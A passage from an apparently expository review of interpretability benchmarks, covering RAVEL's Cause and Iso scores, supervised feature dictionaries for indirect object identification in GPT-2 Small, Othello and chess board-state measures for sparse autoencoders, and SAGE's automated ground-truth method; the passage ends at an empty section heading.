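MDAS is clearly ahead in both settings, but its lead is smaller than it might look from the raw percentages. In the Entity setting, it gains about 12 of the 52 points between doing nothing and a perfect score. The SAE and RLAP score close to what doing nothing would. PCA scores well below 50% because its Cause and Iso scores add up to only about 0.8. Some of its swaps probably ruined the answer for E without producing the one for E′.

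The separate Cause and Iso scores are more informative. For cities in the Entity setting, they are:

| Method | Cause (%) | Iso (%) | Disentangle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| SAE | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| RLAP | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| DBM | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| MDBM | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

DAS changes the target attribute most often but also changes about half of the other answers. The extra terms in MDAS raise Iso by 38 points and lower Cause by 16.

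The SAE's average combines two opposite failures. For language, its Iso is 91.8% and its Cause is 5.0%, so the swap changes very little. For country, its Iso is 40.4% and its Cause is 70.0%, so the swap changes the country and much else. Swapping more dimensions generally raises Cause and lowers Iso, and the researchers picked the setting with the best average of the two. A method that cannot separate an attribute will therefore tend to end up at whichever extreme scores slightly higher.

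Using the harmonic mean instead would also change the ranking. It is low whenever either of two numbers is low, and it is zero for a method that never changes the target. On these city scores, the SAE would get 36.8%, just below PCA at 38.4%, while MDAS would still get 69.8%.

Even MDAS, the best method overall, fails on some attributes. For the past tense of unseen verbs, it changes almost nothing (Iso 88.4%, Cause 1.2%), while DAS changes almost everything (Iso 11.9%, Cause 92.0%). Across all the verb attributes in the Entity setting, MDAS scores 49.5%, hardly better than using no method. It also struggles with the birth years of unseen laureates, where its Cause is 2.0%.

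A method has little to generalise from when almost every entity has a different value, and this limits linear classifiers too. At layer 7, they identified the continent of 96% of unseen cities and the country of 78%, but the past tense of almost no unseen verbs. In the Context setting, they were almost perfect on all 23 attributes, but this is little evidence of how the model stores them, because a classifier that has already seen every entity can recognise each one and recall its label.

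The continent was also much easier to read than to control. A linear classifier could read it well at layer 7, but swapping RLAP's continent subspace at layer 16 produced the intended continent only 21.0% of the time.

### Attributes that stayed together

Some pairs of attributes were hard for every supervised method to separate. When Huang and colleagues trained DAS on a city's country, the swap also changed its language, and vice versa. Latitude and longitude were linked in the same way. MDAS reduced these side effects but could not remove them, though it did separate language from continent.

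The link between country and language might reflect the facts, since you can usually infer one from the other. That can't explain the link between latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues included as the least correlated of their example pairs. Perhaps the model stores a city's coordinates together because it uses them in similar contexts and expresses both as numbers. Sun and colleagues later found that their method also learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude in Llama3-8B.

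Separation improved with depth. Huang and colleagues tracked the country feature found by MDAS across layers and tested it on unseen cities. In the early layers, a subspace learned from some cities did not work for others, and Cause was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 onwards. Iso was only about 0.5 at layer 8 but rose to about 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. One plausible explanation is that the middle layers first gather the city's identity and then retrieve its attributes in forms that later layers can use separately. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes RAVEL, also found that DAS separates the attributes in the middle layers of a different model, whereas replacing the whole vector does not.

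The subspaces could be large. MDAS did well with about 4% of the activation's dimensions, or about 160, but scored best on most attributes with 512 or 2,048. A result like this doesn't show that the model has a single direction for "continent", or that the subspace holds only the continent. Iso covers only the attributes in the dataset, so the same 512 dimensions could also carry a city's climate or population without RAVEL detecting it.

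### Why the supervised methods lead

MDAS minimises a smooth version of the quantity that RAVEL scores. It trains on swaps between entities with known attributes, and RAVEL tests it on more such swaps. The SAE learned its latents without the attributes or the swaps. MDAS can't discover concepts nobody has listed, so the SAE's lower score doesn't mean that it is worse at discovering them. RAVEL's comparison is more useful between methods with the same supervision, such as DBM and DAS, where DAS's advantage is evidence that attributes are spread across entries of the activation.

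Testing on unseen entities or templates limits memorisation, but it offers less protection against a subspace that controls the answer in a way the model itself never does. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by applying DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not control the answers of small networks, but it increasingly could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because it had many more random directions to search. They took this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but it also means that a high score in a very wide network is weaker evidence that the model itself uses the subspace.

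In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report a more direct sign of trouble, using RAVEL's city-to-language task with Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how far a swap shifts the log odds from one answer to the other. Swapping the whole activation at the model's final state before it produces an answer has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Yet swapping only the direction that DAS had learned had a larger effect on all 100 test pairs.

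Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of swapping orthogonal parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. In an invented example, if swapping the whole shifts the log odds by 10 and swapping one part shifts them by 14, swapping the rest must shift them by about −4. DAS can therefore get a larger effect by leaving out whatever pushes against the target answer, without isolating the concept any better, and its cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

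RAVEL counts correct answers and ignores the size of the shift. If DAS shifts the output more than swapping the whole activation would, its score is affected only where the whole swap would not have changed the answer. This may have happened in the city results, where DAS produced the intended answer in 73.0% of cases and PCA in 42.2%, even though PCA swapped much of the activation's variation. The gap could also come from differences in what the two methods leave unswapped, and Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a different model at a different place in the network. Still, a high Cause score for DAS does not by itself measure how much the model uses the subspace DAS finds.

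### One small SAE and one token

The SAE in RAVEL is a poor example of an SAE. Huang and colleagues trained it on far less data than the 15 million vectors that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had used for their toy features. The evaluation also passes the SAE's imperfect reconstruction to the model, so the activation would change even if no latents were swapped. PCA and DAS avoid this problem because their rotations lose no information.

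The per-attribute results suggest that this sometimes mattered. For the award year of unseen laureates, the SAE's Cause was 0.7%, meaning the swap almost never changed the target. Its Iso was only 79.8%, although the unmodified model answers 94.3% of prompts about laureates correctly. Reconstruction error could explain the gap, but so could swapping the wrong latents. For the size of physical objects, Cause was 3.0% and Iso was 95.0%, about the same as the model's normal accuracy. Reconstruction did no visible harm in this case, and the SAE failed because the swap rarely changed the target.

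The selection step is another possible cause. The classifier chose latents that predict an attribute, but the model may not use those latents to answer, so a good dictionary could get a bad score. In its version of RAVEL, *SAEBench* (2025) instead learns which latents to swap.

All of these results also concern a single token. Huang and colleagues note that an attribute could be spread over several tokens or layers, and they present their choice of one token as a baseline for others to improve on. When Sun and colleagues let their method select the tokens in Llama3-8B, it selected more than one in 53% of cases and scored higher than MDAS. But they warn that powerful supervised methods have an incentive to "hack" an evaluation, and more freedom over where to intervene gives them more ways to do so.

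### When the model itself mixes attributes

RAVEL specifies how a successful intervention should change the model's answers, but it doesn't establish that such an intervention exists. Even a perfect featurizer would score below 100% if the model stored two attributes together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with both Cause and Iso equal to 1 may not exist, and they regard a failure to separate attributes as possible evidence about the model's knowledge.

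A verb's forms are a likely example of attributes that a model doesn't store separately. The model could store only the verb's identity, and form "talked" and "talks" from it when needed. There would then be no separate past tense for a method to swap, so it couldn't give "talk" the past tense of "walk" and leave the third-person singular alone. Similarly, if the model works out a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, which RAVEL would count as an error.

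All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which is some evidence that the model doesn't separate those attributes. But all five swap a linear subspace, or a set of individual entries, at the same token, so they would all fail if the model separated country from language at another token or in a nonlinear way.

A successful test can also be ambiguous. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but they could split that subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Swapping both identities changes the relation between the words, so the subspace passed the test without storing the relation itself. RAVEL's Iso score would detect some substitutions of this kind, since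 swapping a city's identity would also change its other attributes, but it would miss one that left all the other listed attributes unchanged.

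## Ground truth from tasks already understood: indirect objects, Othello and chess

A low RAVEL score may reflect a failure of the method or the way the model stores its knowledge. In 2024, two groups tried to reduce this ambiguity by choosing tasks whose relevant variables they already knew. Makelov and colleagues used a sentence-completion task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models that had learned Othello and chess from lists of moves. Both groups first used labels to measure how well a method could do at a given place in the model, then compared SAEs with that standard.

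### Indirect object identification

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence:

- IO, the indirect object, is the name that occurs once (Mary).
- S, the subject, is the name that occurs twice (John).
- Pos, short for position, records whether the IO name comes first or second. Here it comes first.

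Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name and its position. Others carry this information to the last token, where it keeps the "name mover" heads from attending to the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

Researchers usually measure performance on the task by the logit difference, the log probability of the IO name minus that of the S name. It averages about 3.3 on the prompts that Makelov and colleagues used, so the model typically gives the right name about 27 times the probability of the wrong one.

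### A dictionary computed from labels

Makelov and colleagues wanted something of the same kind as an SAE's dictionary, but with a known meaning for every direction. They called it a supervised feature dictionary, and it has one vector for each value of each attribute. To get the vector for "the IO name is Mary" at a particular attention head, they averaged the head's activations over all prompts with that IO name and subtracted the average over all prompts:

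u(IO = Mary) = average of a over prompts with IO = Mary − average of a over all prompts

The reconstruction of an activation adds the overall average ā to the three vectors that describe the prompt:

â = ā + u(IO = Mary) + u(S = John) + u(Pos = first)

Each vector always appears at the same strength, whereas an SAE can vary the strength of a latent. This restriction suits IOI, because a name in the sentence either is Mary or isn't.

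Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently across the prompts. If Mary usually appeared with John, the average for Mary would include much of John's contribution, and the reconstruction would count it twice. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by least squares. *SAGE* (2024), which automates these tests, uses this joint fit.

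The dictionary also provides a way to edit the model's state. To change Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's:

a_edited = a − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = Mike)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have two entries and average (1, 2) over all prompts. They average (3, 2) when the IO name is Mary and (1, 5) when it is Mike. Subtracting the overall average gives a vector of (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 3) for Mike. To change Mary to Mike, the edit subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's, so an activation of (3.2, 1.5) becomes (1.2, 4.5). The rest of the activation stays the same, including anything the dictionary fails to explain.

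The reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well when Makelov and colleagues used another plausible set of attributes, describing each prompt by its first, second and third names. They also tried giving each name separate vectors for the two positions, but this more flexible version mostly reproduced the vectors of the simpler one.

### Reconstruction, control and interpretation

Makelov and colleagues then used three tests to compare supervised dictionaries with two kinds of SAE. They trained one kind on 20,000 IOI prompts and the other on 250 million activations from general web text.

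The first test concerns the reconstruction as a whole. For sufficiency, the researchers replace activations with their reconstructions and check how much of the logit difference remains. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error:

a_new = ā + (a − â)

If the dictionary captures everything relevant to the task, this should hurt the model as much as replacing the activation with the average alone. The necessity score is

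1 − |LD_average − LD_new| / |LD_average − LD_normal|

where LD is the logit difference under each condition. For example, if the normal value is 3.3, the average alone gives 0.3, and removing the reconstruction gives 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. The researchers use the average as a baseline instead of zero because it preserves what all the prompts share, such as their grammar.

The supervised dictionaries did well on both measures. The SAEs trained on IOI prompts were significantly worse but still usable, and the SAEs trained on web text were even worse.

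The second test, sparse controllability, measures how many changes a dictionary needs to alter one attribute. Each edit has a counterfactual prompt that differs from the original only in that attribute. The researchers run the model on the original prompt with activations from the counterfactual one, and treat the resulting prediction as the correct answer. They apply each edit to a group of heads at once, because changing a single head often has little effect.

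Nobody knows in advance which SAE latents to change. A search chooses up to k latents to remove from the original activation or add from the counterfactual one, to bring the result as close as possible to the counterfactual activation. The search runs separately for each prompt and doesn't use the latents' meanings. Enough changes could replace the whole activation even with a poor dictionary, so the researchers also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes.

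Supervised edits, which swap one vector for another at each head, agreed with the correct answer more than 80% of the time. For S, leaving the activations unedited often agreed almost as well, so that attribute is a weak test. In SAEs trained on IOI prompts, editing up to six latents could change Pos and, to a small extent, IO. In SAEs trained on web text, edits often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes even 32 were not enough. Many of these edits discarded nearly the entire reconstruction.

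To check that the search alone didn't produce the results, Makelov and colleagues trained further SAEs on IOI prompts with their decoder directions frozen at random starting values. These SAEs could learn when to use each direction but couldn't change the directions themselves. They did much worse than the ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so the test can distinguish learned directions from random ones. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, which means that on this task, directions learned from general text gave no more control than random directions whose encoder was trained on IOI prompts. Other researchers used frozen baselines again in 2026.

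The third test checks whether the latents have meanings that fit the task. A good description of a latent should have high precision, meaning it is true of most prompts on which the latent is active, and high recall, meaning the latent is active on most prompts of which the description is true. The F₁ score combines them:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a latent is active on 40 prompts, and the IO name is Mary in 36 of them, its precision is 0.9. If Mary is the IO name in 60 prompts altogether, its recall is 0.6 and its F₁ is 0.72. The supervised vectors score 1 by construction. For SAE latents, the researchers also considered combinations of attributes, the gender usually associated with a name, and groups of names.

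Both kinds of SAE had many latents with high scores. In the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, keeping only the interpretable latents, those with an F₁ of at least 0.6, preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed much of it. An SAE can therefore contain interpretable latents that matter to the model's performance and still be awkward to use for changing one attribute.

### A better result with better SAEs

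The first comparison underestimated what SAEs could do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had chosen the SAEs using general measures such as sparsity, an approach they call "unfair to SAEs" in a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024). In the follow-up, they used better training methods and selected the SAEs whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations.

Makelov and colleagues also tried Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Exchanging only two Gated SAE latents was nearly as accurate as a supervised edit, but it removed more of the original reconstruction. TopK SAEs limited to three active latents did better still in most comparisons. The 2025 conference version of the paper describes both types as competitive with supervised dictionaries.

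The selection step partly explains the improvement, because it favoured SAEs that did well on a measure closely related to the test. The TopK result is less open to this objection, since the researchers fixed the number of latents and took the SAE from the end of training. But they chose three latents because they already knew that three attributes mattered. All these SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts, so the improvement doesn't show that an SAE trained on general text would offer similar control.

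### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also used the supervised dictionaries to examine particular failures, including one in a name mover head in layer 10. The head's query, the vector that determines which tokens it attends to, represents both the IO and S names. Removing either attribute changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so both affect the model's output about equally. Yet the SAEs learned a latent for almost every IO name but for very few S names.

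The researchers tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents and a wide range of sparsity penalties. They used 100,000 training examples, which is more than the number of possible combinations of the three attributes. They counted a name as found if some latent had an F₁ above 0.5 for it. No SAE found more than 22 of the dataset's 216 names in the S role.

They called this feature occlusion. The supervised vectors for IO names were slightly longer than those for S names, and the SAE loss gives more weight to larger variation, so the SAEs may have neglected the shorter vectors. To test this, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the IO vectors from the activations. The SAEs then found fewer IO names and more S names. Artificial activations with the same difference in length produced a similar effect when the researchers required a close match, but the effect faded when they accepted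 a looser one.

The other failure, over-splitting, affected Pos. This attribute has only two values, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small subset of prompts with the same value, and the subsets had little overlap and no clear meaning. SAEs with different random seeds or training sets split Pos in ways that were more similar than expected by chance, so randomness in training can't fully explain the splitting.

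A toy model shows that the loss itself can favour splitting. Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clouds with different centres. The natural solution has two latents, one pointing to each centre. They compared this solution with an SAE with 1,000 latents pointing to random locations in the clouds. The larger SAE had a lower loss, presumably because its extra latents could reconstruct some of the variation within each cloud. This held at every sparsity penalty they examined, and more training data would not reverse it.

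Makelov and colleagues note that over-splitting is not necessarily a mistake, since a single two-valued attribute may not be the most economical description of what the model represents. Occlusion is more clearly a fault, because they had shown that the missed attribute affects the output.

### Othello and chess

Board games have many more known variables. Karvonen and colleagues used two small transformers of identical design, each with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 entries. One was trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million chess games between people. The chess model's predicted moves are legal 99.8% of the time. Both models receive only the moves so far, not the board, but a program can replay those moves and list every piece on every square.

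A board-state property is a yes-or-no statement about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, counting the colours separately, which gives 768 properties. Othello also has 64 squares but only two kinds of disc, which gives 128. For chess, the researchers added properties relevant to strategy, such as whether the player to move is in check or has a fork (an attack on several pieces at once).

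They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways. Coverage measures whether the dictionary has a latent for each property:

Coverage = average over properties g of the highest F₁(i, t, g)

Here latent i counts as active when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum, and the highest score is taken over all latents and all values of t from 0 to 0.9.

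Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position:

1. On 1,000 games, find the properties that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On a new position, predict that a property is true if any latent linked to it is active.
3. Compare all the predictions with the real board and compute F₁. Empty squares do not count.
4. Average over the positions in another 1,000 games:

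Reconstruction = average over positions x of the highest F₁(predicted board, real board)

where the highest score is again over thresholds.

An SAE can reconstruct the board well even when its coverage is low. Suppose four latents each activate only on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3. Each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F₁ of 0.4, so coverage for this property is 0.4. Together they identify the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents of this kind, such as those for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

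The best scores for the positions of pieces were:

| Measure | SAE, model with random weights | SAE, trained model | Linear probe, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An appendix gives lower chess scores for the best SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. On either set of figures, SAEs recovered much of the board but less than linear probes did. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their scores show that the information was present in linear form and that the SAEs' latents, read by these rules, didn't capture all of it. Karvonen and colleagues stress that another rule for reading the latents might give quite different results.

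Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the code for the Othello coverage score and found that it divides by 192 properties, including one for each empty square, although only 128 can score above zero. The maximum score is therefore 128/192, or about 0.67. If the 2024 score has the same problem, correcting it would raise the best Othello coverage from 0.52 to 0.78.

### What the board scores depend on

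A high score can come from something simpler than a representation of the board. Chess pieces begin on fixed squares, so the number of moves played is a good guide to where many of them are. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares. This lowered the reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer, which has very little information about the board, from 0.52 to 0.01.

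The strategic properties have no equivalent correction. Some of them are easy to guess from the move list, as the F₁ scores below show:

| Property of the player to move | Linear probe, trained model | SAE reconstruction, trained model | SAE reconstruction, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
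| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The scores for check and en passant are good evidence that the SAE found something the chess model had learned. The score for the queen is almost no evidence, since an SAE on an untrained network scores nearly as high. The low score for forks is ambiguous because even the probe did poorly, so the model may not represent forks linearly, or at all.

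The benchmark is most useful for comparing SAEs with one another. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by the usual measures of sparsity and how well model performance was preserved, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. Cao and colleagues later compared eight types of SAE on the Othello model and found that reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, even though all eight had similar sparsity, with an L0 between 184 and 260.

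### Human attributes and the model's own

All these tests depend on attributes that people chose. In the 2025 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues worry that the concepts in RAVEL and the board-game benchmark, though meaningful to people, may not match the model's computation.

Researchers studying the Othello model first labelled the discs black and white, and needed a nonlinear probe to read the board. Others later found that linear probes worked if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes also work on the chess model with these labels. A benchmark using the original labels would have penalised an SAE for finding the coordinates that the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only positions where white was about to move, so that "mine" always meant white.

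Coverage and reconstruction involve no interventions, so even with suitable labels they can't show that the model uses the board. For Othello, researchers have separate evidence that it does, because they changed the model's next move by editing its representation of the board. But this may not be true of every Othello model. Cao and colleagues cite one, trained on championship games, that treats the same board as different states when different openings lead to it.

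The case for IOI is stronger because Makelov and colleagues tested their attributes before using them to judge SAEs. The supervised dictionaries could reconstruct the relevant activations and control the output. When the researchers split the heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of vectors, most contributions were close to zero, and the large ones mostly fitted the known circuit. They also found an interaction the earlier analysis had missed, in which one name mover head partly suppresses attention to the correct name.

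Still, another set of attributes might work equally well. A model could represent a name as a large vector for its usual gender plus a small correction for the individual name. Suppose the gender vector has length 3, the correction has length 1, and the two are at right angles. The supervised vector for the name would be their sum, and its cosine similarity to the correction would be only 1/√10, or about 0.32. A test based on matching directions would score this dictionary poorly, even though replacing two vectors could change any name.

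This is why the search in the controllability test ignores what latents mean. A dictionary scores well if it can make the change with few latents, whether or not they match the supervised vectors. The follow-up experiments suggest that this distinction matters in practice, because Gated SAEs were better than ordinary ones at editing but their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors.

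The reply answers only part of the objection. The test doesn't require latents for IO, S and Pos, but it does require that a dictionary can be used to change those attributes separately. Makelov and colleagues found one latent that responds to IO names beginning with "E". On ordinary web text, it is active just before words that begin with "E" and makes such words more likely. This latent may be part of how the model copies words, but it's poorly suited to changing one name into another. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their test may judge dictionaries on a task that doesn't suit them, but defend their choice on the grounds that people will want to control attributes such as the IO name, whatever features the model uses.

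### The cost of each task

These tests require much prior knowledge. For IOI, researchers had to find the circuit, choose attributes that fit it, and show that the supervised dictionary worked at each location. The result covers one task in one small model. Makelov and colleagues say the effort grows with the complexity of the task and the number of attributes, but can be limited by testing a few attributes at a few locations. Karvonen and colleagues think the approach depends too heavily on prior understanding of the model for it to work at scale.

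The benchmark from Karvonen and colleagues needs no circuit, and scoring an SAE takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor. But it applies only to models of games whose state a program can calculate. Most text has no such state, and Karvonen and colleagues describe designing comparable measures for natural language as a significant challenge.

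## SAGE and the attempt to derive ground truth automatically

Makelov and colleagues could build their test only because other researchers had already worked out which attention heads complete the sentences about Mary and John. They also had to train separate SAEs for the queries, keys and values of those heads. In October 2024, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues at the University of Oxford tried to remove both requirements with *SAGE*, short for Scalable Autoencoder Ground-truth Evaluation. Their method searches for the relevant places automatically, computes a supervised feature dictionary there, and compares it with public SAEs trained on the residual stream. (An unrelated *SAGE* from November 2025 uses several language models to write and test explanations of SAE latents.)

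### Tasks and attributes

A researcher still has to choose a task and describe its prompts by a few attributes. For IOI, Venhoff and colleagues used the indirect object, the subject and the order of the two names. Their other task relies on induction, a language model's ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Its attributes are two tokens, ind1 and ind2, and their order.

Suppose ind1 is "John" and ind2 is "Mary". In one order, the prompt is a random sequence of tokens, "Mary,John,Mary,John", the same random sequence again, and then "Mary,John,". The right continuation is "Mary". In the other order, "John,John,Mary,Mary" follows the random sequence the first time and "John,John," follows it the second time. The answer is again "Mary". ind1 and ind2 can be any kind of token. Venhoff and colleagues used names in their main experiments and tried other categories on GPT-2 Small.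 All the models they tested gave the right answer at least 95% of the time.

### Finding the places with attribution patching

Researchers can find where a model processes an attribute by comparing its runs on a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs only in that attribute. Activation patching, an interchange intervention, replaces a value in the clean run with the one from the corrupted run and measures the change in the logit difference. Venhoff and colleagues apply it to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input, so each patch changes only what that later component receives.

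Testing every edge this way is slow. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. If e is the activation on an edge and L is the logit difference, then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every edge at once, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) showed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

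The formula assumes that L changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from one value to the other. Suppose L = e² and e goes from 0 to 2. L rises by 4, but its gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the edge looks irrelevant. Venhoff and colleagues therefore average the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs:

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ½(g_clean + g_corrupted)

In the example, the two gradients are 0 and 4. Their average is 2, so the estimate becomes 2 × 2 = 4, which is correct. The average can still fail when L is flat at both ends and changes only in between. The idea comes from Hanna and colleagues, who tried it as a simple alternative to their own method, which averages gradients at several intermediate points. That method did better on only one of six tasks.

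For each attribute, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the scores over 250 prompt pairs. They considered only edges between attention heads at or after the last token that carries an attribute, since the model can't compute the order of two names before it has processed both. The edges with the largest scores are the attribute's "cross-sections". They form two groups, depending on whether patching raises or lowers the logit difference.

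| Model | Tasks | Edges selected per group | SAE sizes (latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | induction | 300 | 32k |
| GPT-2 Small | IOI, induction | 300 | 32k and 128k |
| Gemma-2-2B | induction | 1,600 | 16k and 65k |

Because the scores are estimates, the researchers then tested the selected edges by intervening on the model. They replaced what each edge carries with its average over many prompts, did this for larger and larger subsets of a group, and kept the subset that changed the logit difference most. They dropped any group whose effect was below 60% of the mean across groups. This check removes groups that attribution patching overrated, but it can't recover an edge that attribution patching ranked too low to be selected.

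### The supervised dictionary

At each cross-section, Venhoff and colleagues computed a supervised dictionary from the output of the earlier attention head, using the joint least-squares fit. They consider the fixed strengths of the original IOI dictionaries too restrictive for features in general, so they give each vector a weight, chosen separately for each activation. Let a be the head's output and ā its average over all prompts. If the columns of V are the vectors that describe a prompt, the best weights are

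λ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − ā)

and the reconstruction is ā + Vλ. (The paper prints the solution without subtracting ā, although the minimisation it solves requires this.) The labels decide which vectors to use, and the activation itself decides how strongly.

They fitted each dictionary on 10,000 prompts, but the IOI prompts used only ten names, two orders and two sentence templates, which allow at most 400 different prompts. Makelov and colleagues had used 216 names. The test prompts used the same ten names in a third template, about a trip to a café, while the training templates described a trip to the store and a long argument. Good test results therefore show that the vectors carry over to a very similar sentence.

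### Applying one SAE to many heads

The remaining problem is that public SAEs are mostly trained on the residual stream, while the cross-sections are outputs of single heads. Venhoff and colleagues reason that the residual stream is a sum to which every earlier head has contributed. If a head writes something important into it, an SAE that reconstructs the sum well should have directions for that contribution. Their procedure has three steps:

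1. Run the encoder on the residual stream and list the active latents.
2. Take the dot product of each active latent's direction with the head's output h, and keep the latents whose dot product is at least the average.
3. Find new coefficients that bring the sum of the kept directions as close as possible to h.

If F is the matrix whose columns are the kept directions, the new coefficients are

c = (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀh

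Suppose activations have three entries and the head's output is h = (2, 1, 0.3). Three latents are active in the residual stream, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the encoder gives them strengths of 5, 0.4 and 3. Their dot products with h are 2, 2 and 0.3. The average is about 1.43, so the third latent drops out. The other two directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.6, so their coefficients have to satisfy

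c₁ + 0.6c₂ = 2

0.6c₁ + c₂ = 2

Both are 1.25, and the reconstruction is (2, 1, 0). It misses only the 0.3 in the last entry.

The encoder's strengths of 5 and 0.4 did not affect this result. The encoder determines which latents are candidates, and least squares sets their coefficients, so the procedure tests the decoder's directions more than the encoder's activations. An SAE whose activation strengths were badly wrong would score just as well, provided the right latents were active. The refit can even assign a negative coefficient, which a ReLU encoder never produces. Because adding a direction never worsens a least-squares fit, an SAE with more active latents also has an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of its features.

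A poor reconstruction is also hard to interpret, because the dictionary may lack the feature, or the head's contribution may be too small a part of the residual stream to activate the right latent. SAE training gives more weight to larger variation, as the missing subject names in the IOI study suggested, so some important contributions may not get a direction.

### Results

Venhoff and colleagues repeated two of the three tests from the IOI study, omitting the interpretability test because supervised vectors pass it by construction. They used 250 test prompts and allowed the SAEs 0, 4, 8 or 16 edits, each replacing one latent with another.

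On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and their edits had the intended effect more than 90% of the time in every group. The SAE with 128k latents reconstructed the activations better than the one with 32k, but neither did so as well as the supervised dictionary. When the researchers used the SAEs to edit the subject or the order, even 16 exchanges hardly changed the model's predictions. Edits to the indirect object had some success with the larger SAE but none with the smaller one.

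On the induction task, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 for sufficiency and necessity in all three models, and more than 80% of edits succeeded. The SAEs again did worse. Their best result was on Gemma-2-2B, where the success rate rose from 0% without edits to between 40% and 50% with 16 edits, and the SAE with 65k latents did better than the one with 16k.

The 0% result is as informative as the 50% result. As in the IOI study, an SAE edit can succeed without having any effect when swapping the real activations leaves the prediction unchanged, so edits can be tested only in groups where the swap changes the prediction. The swap did this in every group in Pythia-70M, but in Gemma-2-2B it did so mainly in one group, where patching ind2 lowered the logit difference.

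Some flips are unexpected. Changing the subject of an IOI sentence from John to another name shouldn't alter the answer, Mary, but in the group where patching the subject raises the logit difference, the edited model often predicted a general word such as "the". Venhoff and colleagues suggest that their edits weakened, rather than replaced, the signal that suppresses the repeated name. (Makelov and colleagues had mostly edited the subject in the heads that carry this signal.) A dictionary can therefore score well in this group by reproducing the disruption of the task rather than by controlling the subject's name.

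Venhoff and colleagues regard the IOI results as a successful reproduction of the earlier study, in which SAEs trained on general text also gave little control. This agreement is the main evidence for their reconstruction shortcut. They evaluated only existing residual-stream SAEs, so they could not compare these directly with SAEs trained on the heads' own outputs. They also did not repeat the earlier baseline with random decoder directions, which would be especially useful here because refitted coefficients can make even arbitrary directions look better than they are. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 40% to 50% on Gemma-2-2B comes from what the SAEs learned.

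### What attribution patching can miss

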